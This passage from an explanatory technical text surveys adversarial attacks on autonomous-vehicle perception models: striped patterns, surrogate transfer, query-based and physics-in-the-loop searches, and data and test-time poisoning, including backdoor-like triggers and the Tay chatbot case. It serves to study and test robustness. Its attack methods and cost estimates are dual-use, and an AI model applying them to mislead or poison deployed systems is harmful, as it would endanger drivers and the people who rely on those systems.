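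However, stripes do not always work. When *DepthVanish* tested a patch with a simple repeating pattern 7 meters away, the estimated distance was 7.1 meters. Its own attack had to optimize the gaps within the pattern. The results are compatible because the studies used different patterns and models, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues' attack depends on how the pattern falls on the pixels. An attacker therefore can't count on arbitrary stripes to control an obstacle's apparent distance.

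Stereo cameras can also mistake two different things for the same object. *DoubleStar* (2021) used strong lights to create glowing spots of lens flare in both pictures. The software matched one spot with the other and reported an obstacle that did not exist. Similarly, in work by He and colleagues, a scratch over only one lens made a stereo camera report a surface about 2 meters away when the real one was 21 meters away.

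The flare and the scratch are clearly attacks on the sensor. The stripes are harder to classify. A bystander would see them and an ideal camera would record them, so by the check used for other attacks, the attacker has changed the object, or the light on it if the pattern is projected. But the weakness is in the stereo camera, because two ideal cameras would record the pattern's edges and small irregularities exactly, and these details would usually reveal the correct match.

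Someone looking for the attacker's work would therefore find it on the object, and could end the attack by painting over the stripes or switching off the projector. To an engineer, the problem is a fault in the sensor, which would remain even if nobody attacked it. Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same errors can happen naturally, and that a fence with regular bars can be enough to cause one.

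## White-box and black-box attacks in the physical world

The attacks described so far require very different levels of knowledge about the target. Eykholt and colleagues knew every parameter of the classifier they fooled with stickers, whereas an attacker may confuse a stereo camera with a striped pattern without knowing anything about the network that processes its images.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know even the training data and the hyperparameters (settings the developers chose for training), while black-box attackers see at most the outputs. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters, or the parameters without the training data.

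Researchers use these terms inconsistently. According to Ji and colleagues, an attack is commonly called gray-box if the attacker designs a pattern with full knowledge of one model and then uses it against another. Vassilev and colleagues list the same approach among black-box methods, since the attacker knows nothing about the second model.

### More than one box

All these definitions were written with a model in mind, but a physical attack has to pass through much more than a model. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write out the path from a printed patch to a detector's output:

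$$y = h(g(S(A(x, p, \tau))))$$

The innermost function, $A$, places the patch $p$ in the scene $x$ under physical conditions $\tau$, such as the angle and the light. Then $S$ resizes and normalizes the picture, $g$ extracts features from it, and $h$ turns the features into boxes and labels. The model consists only of $g$ and $h$. A real vehicle also runs the camera's image processing before $S$, and tracking and planning after $h$.

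An attacker may know one part of this path perfectly and another not at all, as several of the attacks in earlier sections illustrate.

| Attack | Model | Camera and scene | Rest of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | Fully known | Sampled in photographs of the sign | Not tested |
| Projected patterns (Gnanasambandam and colleagues) | Fully known | Measured with six test images | Not tested |
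| Infrared squares (Zimmer and colleagues) | Scores needed | Measured, with a camera the team chose | Not tested |
| Pulsed light (Domeke and colleagues) | Not needed | Method of merging exposures unknown | Only the display observed |

The label "white-box" usually describes only the attacker's knowledge of the model. Someone who had stolen a car's model might still not know how its camera merges exposures, and a mechanic could measure everything about the camera without learning any of the model's parameters.

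### White-box attacks and the simulated camera

Knowing the model lets the attacker compute gradients, but the model's gradient applies to pixels in the picture, and the attacker controls only the pattern they send to the printer. The chain rule, which carries gradients through a renderer to a car's paint, also carries them back through a simulated camera and printer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial r} \cdot \frac{\partial r}{\partial \delta}$$

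Here $\delta$ is the pattern in the file, $r$ is the printed pattern, and $x$ is the picture that reaches the model. The first factor on the right comes from the model and is exact. The second and third factors come from the attacker's simulation. The second describes how the picture changes when the print changes, and the third describes how the print changes when the file changes.

A mistake in the simulation can reverse the result. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit of red added to the patch in the picture, and by 3 for each unit added to the rest of the sign. The simulated camera leaves the rest of the sign alone, so a patch that is one unit redder seems to raise the loss by 2. But the real camera corrects its color balance and takes half a unit of red out of the whole picture. The patch ends up half a unit redder, the rest of the sign half a unit less red, and the loss changes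 by

$$2 \times 0.5 - 3 \times 0.5 = -0.5$$

An attacker who followed the simulated gradient would weaken the attack with each step, despite knowing the model perfectly. Expectation over transformation helps only if some of the simulated conditions are close to what the real camera does.

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much of an attack's effect remains after printing. They used two existing attacks, each against a different detector, to make patches for five objects. They added the patches to image files, then printed them on an industrial printer and photographed them from half a meter away. The table gives the detectors' average confidence in the correct object.

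| Detector | No patch | Patch added to the file | Patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The printed patches kept about a fifth to a quarter of their digital effect. The team used the attacks' default settings, so patches designed with penalties for unprintable colors might have lost less.

Biton and colleagues attribute the loss partly to color. They report that the largest change in any pixel averaged 221 (out of a possible 255) between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones, compared with 75 between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The percentage of pixels that changed is a less informative measure of the damage, because it was 99 percent after printing and already 78 percent between the repeated photographs.

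### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker who cannot examine the target can design the pattern on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Some attackers query the target and train the surrogate on its outputs, while others use existing models and never query the target. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that different models learn overlapping boundaries between categories, so a change that crosses one model's boundary can cross another's. They also cite research finding that the success of transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

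A pattern optimized on a single surrogate may exploit weaknesses that no other model has. To avoid this, attackers often optimize on several surrogates at once:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{m} \alpha_m \, L_m(\delta)$$

$L_m$ is the attacker's loss on surrogate $m$, which falls as the attack gets stronger, and $\alpha_m$ is that surrogate's weight. Zhu and colleagues optimized a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on SSD, a detector they had not used in the design. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, out of 100, on a standard set of photographs with the patches added digitally.

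| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Earlier attack, made on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| New attack, made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

Any patch lowers the score by covering part of an object, so the white patch is the right comparison. The new patch lowered SSD's score by 20 points more than the white patch did and Faster R-CNN's by 16 more, although Faster R-CNN was one of the surrogates. This is good evidence of digital transfer. Removing the method for adjusting the weights during the search, which Zhu and colleagues present as a main contribution, raised the scores by at most 0.4 points. The smoothness penalty mattered much more on Faster R-CNN, which scored 37.8 without it.

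There is less evidence that patches transfer after printing. Zhu and colleagues describe high success rates in the physical world, but they support this with pictures and don't give a rate. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports strong digital transfer to some unknown models, but describes its physical transfer results as "not good enough to be reported". If other teams also leave out weak results, published transfer rates are higher than an attacker should expect.

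In Ji and colleagues' physical tests, printed signs made to mislead the classifier Gtsrb-CNN also misled three other classifiers, though less often. In digital tests, patterns made on Gtsrb-CNN often worked on the other three, but patterns made on those three rarely worked on Gtsrb-CNN. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't tell in advance which of these cases applies.

### What a query costs

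Querying the target avoids the need for a surrogate. A score-based attacker sees the model's confidence scores, while a decision-based attacker sees only its final answer. With scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one number in the pattern slightly in each direction and comparing the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_i} \approx \frac{L(\delta + s\,e_i) - L(\delta - s\,e_i)}{2s}$$

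Here $\delta_i$ is one number in the pattern, $s$ is the size of the change, and $e_i$ means that only this number changes. Each number takes two trials. A color patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 numbers, so a single gradient takes 60,000 trials. A triangular shadow has six numbers, so its gradient takes 12.

An attacker may need only minutes to run 60,000 queries on a computer. Physical trials take longer because the attacker has to print or project each altered pattern, put it in place, photograph it or wait for the target to drive past, and find out how the model responded. Even at ten seconds per trial, which is optimistic for anything except a projector, 60,000 trials would take about a week of nonstop work.

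| Pattern | Numbers to choose | Trials per gradient | Time per gradient | Time for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color patch, 100 by 100 pixels | 30,000 | 60,000 | 7 days | 1.9 years |
| Triangular shadow | 6 | 12 | 2 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Noise makes the patch even less practical. If changing one pixel alters the score by 0.0001, but the score varies by 0.01 between photographs of the same scene, the attacker must average about 10,000 photographs to bring the noise down to the size of the effect. Physical attackers therefore look for patterns that can be described with few numbers, methods that need fewer trials, or a way to run their queries on a computer.

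### Searching without gradients

Estimating gradients may not work even with only six numbers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, tried this for shadows on road signs and found that the estimates often exploded or vanished. They suggest this happens because the shadow's corners sit on whole pixels, and each pixel is either inside the shadow or outside it. A tiny movement of a corner may change no pixels, which gives a gradient of zero. A slightly larger movement can darken several pixels at once, and dividing that jump by a small distance gives a huge gradient.

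They turned to particle swarm optimization, which Yuan and colleagues later used for fluorescent ink. Each "particle" is one candidate shadow, a list $z$ of six coordinates. In the method's standard form, every particle moves according to

$$v \leftarrow w\,v + a\,(z_{\text{own}} - z) + c\,(z_{\text{all}} - z), \qquad z \leftarrow z + v$$

The velocity $v$ combines the particle's previous movement, a pull toward the best position it has found ($z_{\text{own}}$), and a pull toward the best position any particle has found ($z_{\text{all}}$). The weights $w$, $a$ and $c$ set the strength of each, usually with some randomness. Suppose a corner is at horizontal position 40 and not moving, its own best position is 50, and the swarm's best is 70. If $a$ and $c$ are both one half, the corner moves 5 + 15 = 20, to 60. The method only compares candidates' scores, so the score doesn't have to change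 smoothly.

With shadows of average darkness, the search succeeded on 98.2 percent of a set of US signs and 90.5 percent of a set of German ones. Successful attacks took an average of 91 queries on the US signs and 127 on the German ones. All of these queries used simulated shadows. To make a shadow robust enough for the real world, the team averaged each candidate's score over 11 versions of the picture, so each candidate took 11 queries instead of one.

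The attack by Zhong and colleagues also requires knowing how dark shadows are at the scene, which the attacker measures by casting a test shadow on the real sign before the search. When shaded areas kept 70 percent of their lightness, instead of the average 43 percent, the success rate fell to 73 percent on the US signs and 67 percent on the German ones.

The team tested only the finished shadow outdoors. They shaded a speed limit sign with a piece of cardboard and filmed it while approaching, and the classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames. It gave the same wrong answer in 96 percent of them, so a majority vote over several frames would not have corrected the error. As in Eykholt and colleagues' test, the researchers located the sign in each frame by hand.

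#### Changing every pixel at once

Patches have too many numbers for a swarm of this kind to search easily. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, use an evolution strategy, which changes every pixel at random in each trial:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \frac{\eta}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a random pattern of changes, $r_i$ is how well the patch with those changes did compared with the others, and $\eta$ is the step size. The weight $r_i$ is positive if the changes helped and negative if they hurt. With 20 random patterns, a step takes 20 trials instead of 60,000, but its direction is much less accurate.

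The PatchBandit attack also chooses where to put the patch and enlarges it only when the search stops making progress. An attack counts as successful if the detector's confidence in its original top label falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less.

| Detector | Success rate | Median queries | Median share of the picture covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 1,079 | 8.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 177 | 0.9% |
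| YOLOS | 59.1% | 290 | 8.3% |

Two of these results should be treated with caution. The paper's text gives a median of 49 queries for the 77.5 percent success rate, but its results table gives 1,079. The same table lists a drop in confidence of only 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 89.7 percent because an attack counts as a success only if confidence drops by at least 0.25.

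MohajerAnsari and colleagues compare PatchBandit's query count with the roughly 110,000 queries an earlier attack needed. That attack produced one patch for use on many pictures, but PatchBandit starts again for each picture, so at 1,079 queries per picture it would reach the same total after about 100 pictures. A larger patch can also reduce the number of queries needed. On YOLOv5, a fixed patch covering 14.8 percent of the picture needed a median of 133 queries and succeeded 71.1 percent of the time.

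These searches also ran on a computer. The team printed patches for a small physical test, but not a new one for every query.

### Attacks that need no model

Sensor attacks can work without a surrogate model or queries to the target model. LiDAR spoofing, for example, depends on the timing of light pulses, which the attacker can work out without knowing the detector's parameters. The attacker does need to know how the sensor works, but may be able to learn this by studying another unit of the same product.

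The outcome still depends on how the model interprets the false data. In the ATLAS benchmark, the same kind of false car fooled some detectors more often than others. An attacker who can corrupt the measurement without a model may therefore still need one to predict what the vehicle will do.

### Optimizing with real hardware

Attackers can also replace the simulated printer and camera with real equipment. In physics-in-the-loop optimization, they produce each candidate pattern in the real scene, photograph it and use the result to choose the next one. The photograph already reflects the effects of the surface's color, the ambient light and the camera's processing. Projectors suit this method because they can display a new pattern without printing.

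In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected patterns onto furniture in a one-twelfth-scale room to make objects disappear from a depth map, a picture in which each pixel holds an estimated distance. The attack needs the depth maps that the estimation model produces, but none of its parameters.

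Their search is an evolution strategy that keeps a best guess and a spread for every color value in the pattern. In each round, it draws a few dozen patterns around the guess, projects and photographs them all, and moves the guess toward those that worked best. The number of patterns per round is

$$\lambda = 4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$$

where $n$ is the number of color values and the brackets mean rounding down. For the 30,000 values of a 100 by 100 patch, this gives 34 patterns per round, compared with 60,000 trials for one full gradient. The search still needs many rounds. The team used 28 to 32 patterns per round for 800 to 1,700 rounds, so their longest run projected 54,400 patterns. At one second per pattern, that would take about 15 hours.

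The longest run targeted Depth Anything v2, the newest model they tested. Kusakabe and colleagues measured how much of the object remained in the depth map:

$$e = \text{average of } \frac{|d_{\text{attack}} - d_{\text{background}}|}{|d_{\text{normal}} - d_{\text{background}}|}$$

A value of 1 means the object is fully present, and 0 means its estimated distance equals the background's. The attack on a model locker reached 0.312. For a full-size locker 2 meters away, with a wall behind it at 3 meters, this would correspond to an average estimated distance of about 2.7 meters.

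The team also compared real hardware with simulation, using an older depth model. A pattern designed in simulation made half of the locker vanish in the simulated scene but had a much weaker effect when projected onto the real scene. The pattern designed on real hardware was about as effective in the real scene as the first pattern was in simulation.

Biton and colleagues used a projector to replace the printed patches that had lost most of their effect. Their method, PAPLA, projects an existing attack's current patch onto the object, photographs the scene and uses the attack to update the patch. They do not state what access to the detector this requires. MohajerAnsari and colleagues list DPatch, one of the attacks Biton and colleagues adapted, as white-box, so PAPLA is probably not always black-box. Real hardware also doesn't supply every part of the gradient. A photograph gives the correct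 loss, but even an attacker with the model's gradients has to estimate how changing the projected pattern would change the photograph.

In the laboratory, the projected patches worked far better than the printed ones. The table gives YOLOv3's confidence in four objects. In the stereo test, the detector received images from two lenses, and the team used the higher of the two scores.

| Object | Printed patch, one lens | PAPLA, one lens | PAPLA, two lenses |
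|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The team designed one patch digitally and printed it, and designed the other in the real scene and projected it, so the comparison changes both the design method and the display method. Some of the improvement may come from the projector's light rather than the design method. Projecting the digital patch, or a plain square of equally bright light, would have separated these effects.

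In an outdoor test of a different attack, the YOLOv4 detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. The scores fluctuated during the search, so an average over many photographs would have been more reliable than the value after the last step.

In the laboratory, the projected patches unexpectedly worked better from farther away. They typically lowered the detector's confidence in a small model car by less than 1 percent at half a meter and by 77 percent at 1.5 meters. Beyond that distance, the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the attack was most effective where the detector was already close to failing.

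Patches designed on real hardware also worked less well on detectors other than their target. Patches that PAPLA made for YOLOv3 lowered that detector's confidence by an average of 85 percent, but that of four others by an average of only 22 percent. The stop sign patch reduced YOLOv3's confidence to zero and had no effect on three of the other four.

Both methods need a stationary object and a clear line of sight for the whole search. Kusakabe and colleagues' attack treats the model as a black box, but the team controlled the camera and the room, and could read the depth map after each of tens of thousands of trials. An attacker could not expect that much access to a stranger's car. Such access is much more realistic for a company testing its own product or one it has bought, and Kusakabe and colleagues recommend the method for examining commercial systems whose internals are secret.

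### Are black-box attacks more realistic?

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they require no knowledge of the system and use interfaces intended for normal use. This fits attacks on an online service that accepts pictures and returns scores, but a car's normal interface reveals much less. The driver may see a speed limit on the display or feel the car brake, but does not see a confidence score for every object. An attack that needs thousands of scores may therefore be as hard to carry out against a car as one that needs the model's parameters.

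Attackers outside the laboratory may not optimize anything. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to deceive its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. In a later fraud case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driver's licenses verified. These attackers fit the definition of black-box, but their methods have little in common with a search that makes a thousand queries.

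White-box tests are meant to show how a system holds up against the best-informed attacker. An attacker who knows the model can use every pattern available to one who doesn't, and has better ways to find the harmful ones. Withstanding a thorough white-box attack is therefore stronger evidence of a system's safety than withstanding a black-box one.

For physical attacks, this holds only if the tester also knows the camera and the scene. Biton and colleagues' printed patches left YOLOv3 with an average confidence of 0.88, from which a tester could have concluded that the detector was fairly safe, but the projected patches lowered its confidence much further. A worst-case test should therefore combine the model's gradients with real hardware, or with a simulation checked against it.

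The difference in knowledge also shrinks when developers publish a model's parameters, or weights. Anyone can then compute gradients and run unlimited queries without access to a vehicle. InternVL2.5, which Burbano and colleagues attacked with printed signs in a driving system, is one such open model. If a manufacturer trains such a model further on its own data, an attacker with the original has gray-box knowledge, because they know the architecture and the starting parameters but not the final ones. They can use the original as a surrogate, which is probably closer to the target than an unrelated model. How well a pattern made this way transfers to a production car depends on the camera, the tracker and the planner as well as the model.

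## When an attack counts as evasion and when as poisoning

A manufacturer that trains its models on recordings from its own cars gives attackers a second opening. They can try to mislead the finished model, or to get altered recordings into the material from which the next model learns. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks in the same way, by the stage of learning. Evasion happens at deployment and poisoning during training, when the attacker may control some of the training data, their labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. Inserting or changing training samples is data poisoning, and taking control of the parameters themselves is model poisoning. (A backdoor needs both stages, because someone has to plant the behavior during training and show the model the trigger later.)

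### The two problems as formulas

In evasion, the attacker changes one input $x$ to make the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible, while the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. In data poisoning, the attacker changes training samples and the parameters respond. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write this as an optimization on two levels:

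$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\, L(\theta(\delta),\, x,\, y) \,\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training. The developer looks for the parameters that give the smallest total loss on the training samples $x_i$, without knowing that each contains a change $\delta_i$. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal of making the resulting parameters do badly on unaltered pictures $x$ from the distribution $D$. Because these pictures are unaltered, $\delta$ affects the loss on them only through $\theta$. An attacker who wants errors on a few particular inputs would replace the average with the loss on those inputs.

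Suppose a classifier tells stop signs from speed limit signs by their redness, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its only parameter is a threshold, which training sets halfway between the average redness of the two classes. If the training data has four stop signs at 80 and four speed limit signs at 20, the threshold is 50. An evasion attacker puts white tape on a stop sign until its redness drops to 45. The classifier labels that sign a speed limit sign, but the threshold is still 50 and all other signs get the same labels as before.

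A poisoning attacker instead adds four pictures of ordinary stop signs, labeled "speed limit", to the training set. The average redness of the "speed limit" pictures rises to 50, which raises the threshold to 65. The classifier now misreads a faded stop sign with a redness of 60, although nobody has altered the sign.

### The parameter test

An attack counts as poisoning if the attacker's change entered anything that the developer, or the system itself, used to compute the model's parameters. It counts as evasion if the change reached the model only as an input to process.

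Whether a physical attack counts as evasion or poisoning depends on whether it misleads a finished model or enters the training data, not on its material or date. Tape, projected light and false laser pulses can all mislead a finished model, and all of them can end up in a training recording. Someone could put a patterned sign beside a road a year before the developers train their model, and the attack would still be evasion if the sign appeared in none of the training data.

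Attackers can also poison a model after its release if it continues to learn. Vassilev and colleagues describe three such cases. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, and the company took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let later malicious emails through. Someone also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family.

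### One stop sign, three outcomes

The stop sign with white tape can be part of an evasion or poisoning attack, or even improve the next model. The table reuses the redness classifier and assumes that a car collecting training data photographs the sign twice.

| What happens to the taped sign | New threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A passing car misreads it, and no training data include it | 50 (unchanged) | Evasion |
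| The developer trains on both pictures with the label "speed limit" | 54.2 | Poisoning: the classifier also misreads untouched stop signs with a redness from 50 to 54 |
| The developer trains on both pictures with the label "stop" | 44.2 | The classifier now reads the taped sign correctly |

In the last outcome, the classifier would also misclassify a speed limit sign with a redness of 47 as a stop sign.

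A neural network has far more parameters and may learn to treat taped signs as a separate group. The harm from wrong labels then depends on how common they are within that group. Suppose the network cannot tell $n$ training pictures apart, and $n_k$ of them have the label $k$. If $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to that label, its total loss on the group, in the usual form, is

$$-\sum_k n_k \log p_k, \qquad \text{which is smallest when} \quad p_k = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

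If six of ten taped signs in the training data are labeled "speed limit", a network that recognizes the tape will learn to give that label a probability of 60 percent for taped signs. If it can't distinguish the ten taped signs from 990 clean ones, it will learn a probability of only 0.6 percent for all of them. A few wrong labels can therefore greatly change the network's predictions for taped signs while barely affecting its predictions for other signs.

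A person who labels the pictures will usually recognize a taped stop sign. A wrong label is more likely if the developer saves work by having an earlier model propose the labels, because tape that misleads the earlier model also produces the wrong label for the next one. The same tape would then be evasion against the first model and poisoning against the second. Labels from outside the training process are common in computer security, where attackers can submit files and antivirus software labels them.

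### When correct labels do harm

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters training samples but keeps their correct labels. Fowl and colleagues showed how harmful this can be. Finding the most harmful alterations exactly is a two-level problem that is impractical for neural networks, because each step of the search would have to account for a whole training run. They solved an ordinary evasion problem instead. They trained a model on clean pictures, kept its parameters fixed, and altered every training picture so that this model misclassified it. Then they trained new models from scratch on the altered pictures with the original labels.

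The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. The attack changed each pixel by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A standard network reached 94.6 percent accuracy on clean test pictures after normal training, 90.5 percent after training on pictures with random noise, and 6.3 percent after training on the adversarial examples, which is below the 10 percent expected from random guessing. The attack also worked on networks with other architectures, so the attacker did not need to know which one the victim would train.

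The poisoned networks correctly labeled more than 99.9 percent of their altered training pictures, but only 6 to 11 percent of the same pictures without the alterations. According to Fowl and colleagues, a perturbation that makes a picture of a dog look like a cat to the first model adds features that are useful for recognizing cats. A new model trained on that picture with the label "dog" learns to associate those features with dogs, and later calls clean pictures of cats dogs. When the researchers gave the altered pictures the wrong labels that the first model had assigned, accuracy on clean pictures rose from 6.3 to 75.7 percent. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because only the labels had changed.

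By the same reasoning, if every stop sign in a training set had stickers that made it resemble a speed limit sign to an existing model, a new model trained on that set with correct labels could learn to read clean speed limit signs as stop signs. Adversarial training, a defense, also uses adversarial examples with correct labels, but it creates new perturbations throughout training, so the model has to learn to give the right answer for many small changes to each picture. The poisoned networks only had to fit one fixed change per picture.

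The share of altered pictures also matters. The table compares accuracy after training on only the clean pictures in CIFAR-10 with accuracy after training on the whole set, where all the other pictures are poisoned.

| Clean share of the training set | Clean part only | Clean and poisoned parts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 93.9% | 93.7% |

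When the training set also contained clean pictures, the poisoned ones taught the model almost nothing but did little damage. Altering half of all the pictures would have lowered accuracy by only about two points compared with normal training. This kind of poisoning is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who can reach only a few road signs. One or two correctly labeled pictures of a taped sign are more likely to help the next model than to harm it.

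### Poisoning from the roadside

An attacker could poison a model solely by altering the places where developers collect data, but only if a recording car passes the altered object, the developer selects those pictures for training, and the model learns something harmful from them. If a recording car passes a taped sign five times and captures 50 frames each time, and the developer keeps one frame in a hundred, only two or three pictures of the sign would reach the training set. The attacker also could not check the labels, and would not know whether the attack had worked until the next model was available.

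Poisoning a model through physical signals is easier in industrial plants. Some plants use models to detect attacks on their control systems, and operators often retrain these models on data from normal operation because the plant's signals drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which someone imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining. The detector learns to accept these signals as normal and later misses a real attack. The attacker doesn't need to open the training files, because the plant records the false signals as training data.

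A roadside attack would work on the same principle, but a car's model learns from many roads rather than from a single site, as a plant's detector does. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. None of the documented cases they list involves a camera. The targets were a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware service, all of which accepted material directly from strangers.

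### Models that adapt while in use

A model that learned from pictures taken in clear weather may do badly in fog. Test-time adaptation tries to correct this by letting the model adjust to the pictures it receives in use, although these have no labels. After each batch of pictures $B_t$, the system updates some of its parameters, for example with the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta_t,\, B_t)$$

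The step size is $\eta$, and $L_{\text{adapt}}$ is a loss that the system can compute without labels. TENT, one of the simpler methods, uses the model's uncertainty as the loss, so each step makes the model more confident in its answers.

By the parameter test, an attack using a picture in $B_t$ is poisoning because the system uses the picture to compute $\theta_{t+1}$, even though the picture is also an input to a deployed model, as in evasion. The literature has settled on a similar name, "test-time poisoning," which *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) uses for malicious inputs that steer a model's adaptation during deployment. The effects can outlast the attack. In one experiment in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), feeding the poisoned model clean pictures afterward brought its accuracy back to only 64.47 percent.

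*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by giving the attacker too much access. In some of those studies, the attacker could read the model's current parameters or other users' pictures. In others, the attacker could insert all the poisoned pictures before adaptation began. In the team's own tests, the attacker knew only the original model and the answers to their own queries. The table gives the share of other users' pictures that the model misclassified, on a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and similar damage. DIA is an earlier attack that the team adapted to these stricter limits.

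| Adaptation method | No attack | DIA | Stronger of the team's two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

Without adaptation, the model's error rate was 43.8 percent, so under the strongest attack TENT did much worse than the unadapted model, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all the benefit of adapting. Both use a moving average of the model's parameters, which limits the influence of any one batch. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed, but this doesn't apply to TENT. Hiding TENT's current parameters from the attacker did not protect it. When the attacker trained a surrogate model on the answers to their queries, the error rate was as high as when they had the real parameters.

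#### Averages that last for one batch

Many networks also use statistics from the current batch, and these are harder to classify. Batch normalization rescales each value $z$ inside the network by the mean $\mu_B$ and the spread $\sigma_B$ of the same value across the batch:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

Suppose a clean picture gives a value of 6 in a batch with a mean of 4 and a spread of 2, so its rescaled value is 1. If an attacker's pictures raise the mean to 8 without changing the spread, the clean picture's rescaled value becomes −1. The network may now misread the picture, although nobody has altered it or any learned parameter.

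Whether this attack is poisoning depends on whether the system keeps the statistics it calculates. If it calculates new statistics for every batch and discards the old ones, the attack ends with the batch and is better described as evasion, although unusually, one person's input changes the result for another. If the system stores a running average for later use, the attacker's pictures change the model itself and the attack is poisoning. Su and colleagues similarly criticize the original DIA because its poisoned pictures could be tailored to the current batch's statistics instead of corrupting the adaptation itself.

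Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, produced backdoor-like behavior in this way in a model whose training had not been poisoned. The attacker submits altered pictures to a shared service. When another user's picture in the same batch contains a chosen trigger, the model gives it the attacker's label, while its answers to other pictures stay close to normal. On the damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, the model gave the attacker's label to 79 to 96 percent of pictures with a trigger, compared with about 3 percent without an attack.

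It isn't clear whether to call this poisoning. The service uses the altered pictures to update its parameters before it answers. However, the attacker searches for those pictures using the original parameters and relies on how pictures in a batch affect each other, so part of the effect probably comes from the temporary statistics. Testing the model after the attack on a clean batch containing the trigger would help separate that part from the effect of the parameter update, since only a change in stored values could still produce the attacker's label.

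The trigger could be a physical object in front of another user's camera, but the experiments added it to image files. If a car adapted only to its own camera, an attacker could not submit pictures to it, as they could to a shared service, and would have to keep altered objects in its view long enough to influence the updates.

### Stored data that are not parameters

Systems also store information that training did not produce. When a person registers with a face recognition system, a trained network $f_{\theta}$ typically turns their photograph into a list of numbers, the template $t$. Later, the system accepts a new photograph $x$ if its numbers are close enough to the template:

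$$t = f_{\theta}(x_{\text{registered}}), \qquad \text{accept if } \lVert f_{\theta}(x) - t \rVert < \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest difference the system allows. Someone who wears adversarial glasses for the first photograph changes $t$, perhaps so that another person can later pass as the wearer. The effect lasts as long as the system keeps the template, but $\theta$ stays the same. Under the parameter test, this is evasion, though its result is stored. The same applies when a robot builds a map from false LiDAR points.

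A template is also a set of numbers computed from data, and it helps determine the system's answers, so for some methods the distinction between templates and learned parameters fails. A nearest-neighbor classifier compares each new picture with stored examples and has no other learned parameters, so adding a false example is poisoning. A map could also be a neural network that the robot trains on its recordings, in which case false points would poison that network. For an ordinary face template, the distinction is useful because the repairs differ. Deleting one template ends the attack, while a poisoned network must be retrained, which would affect people whose templates are correct.

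#### "Trust poisoning" between vehicles

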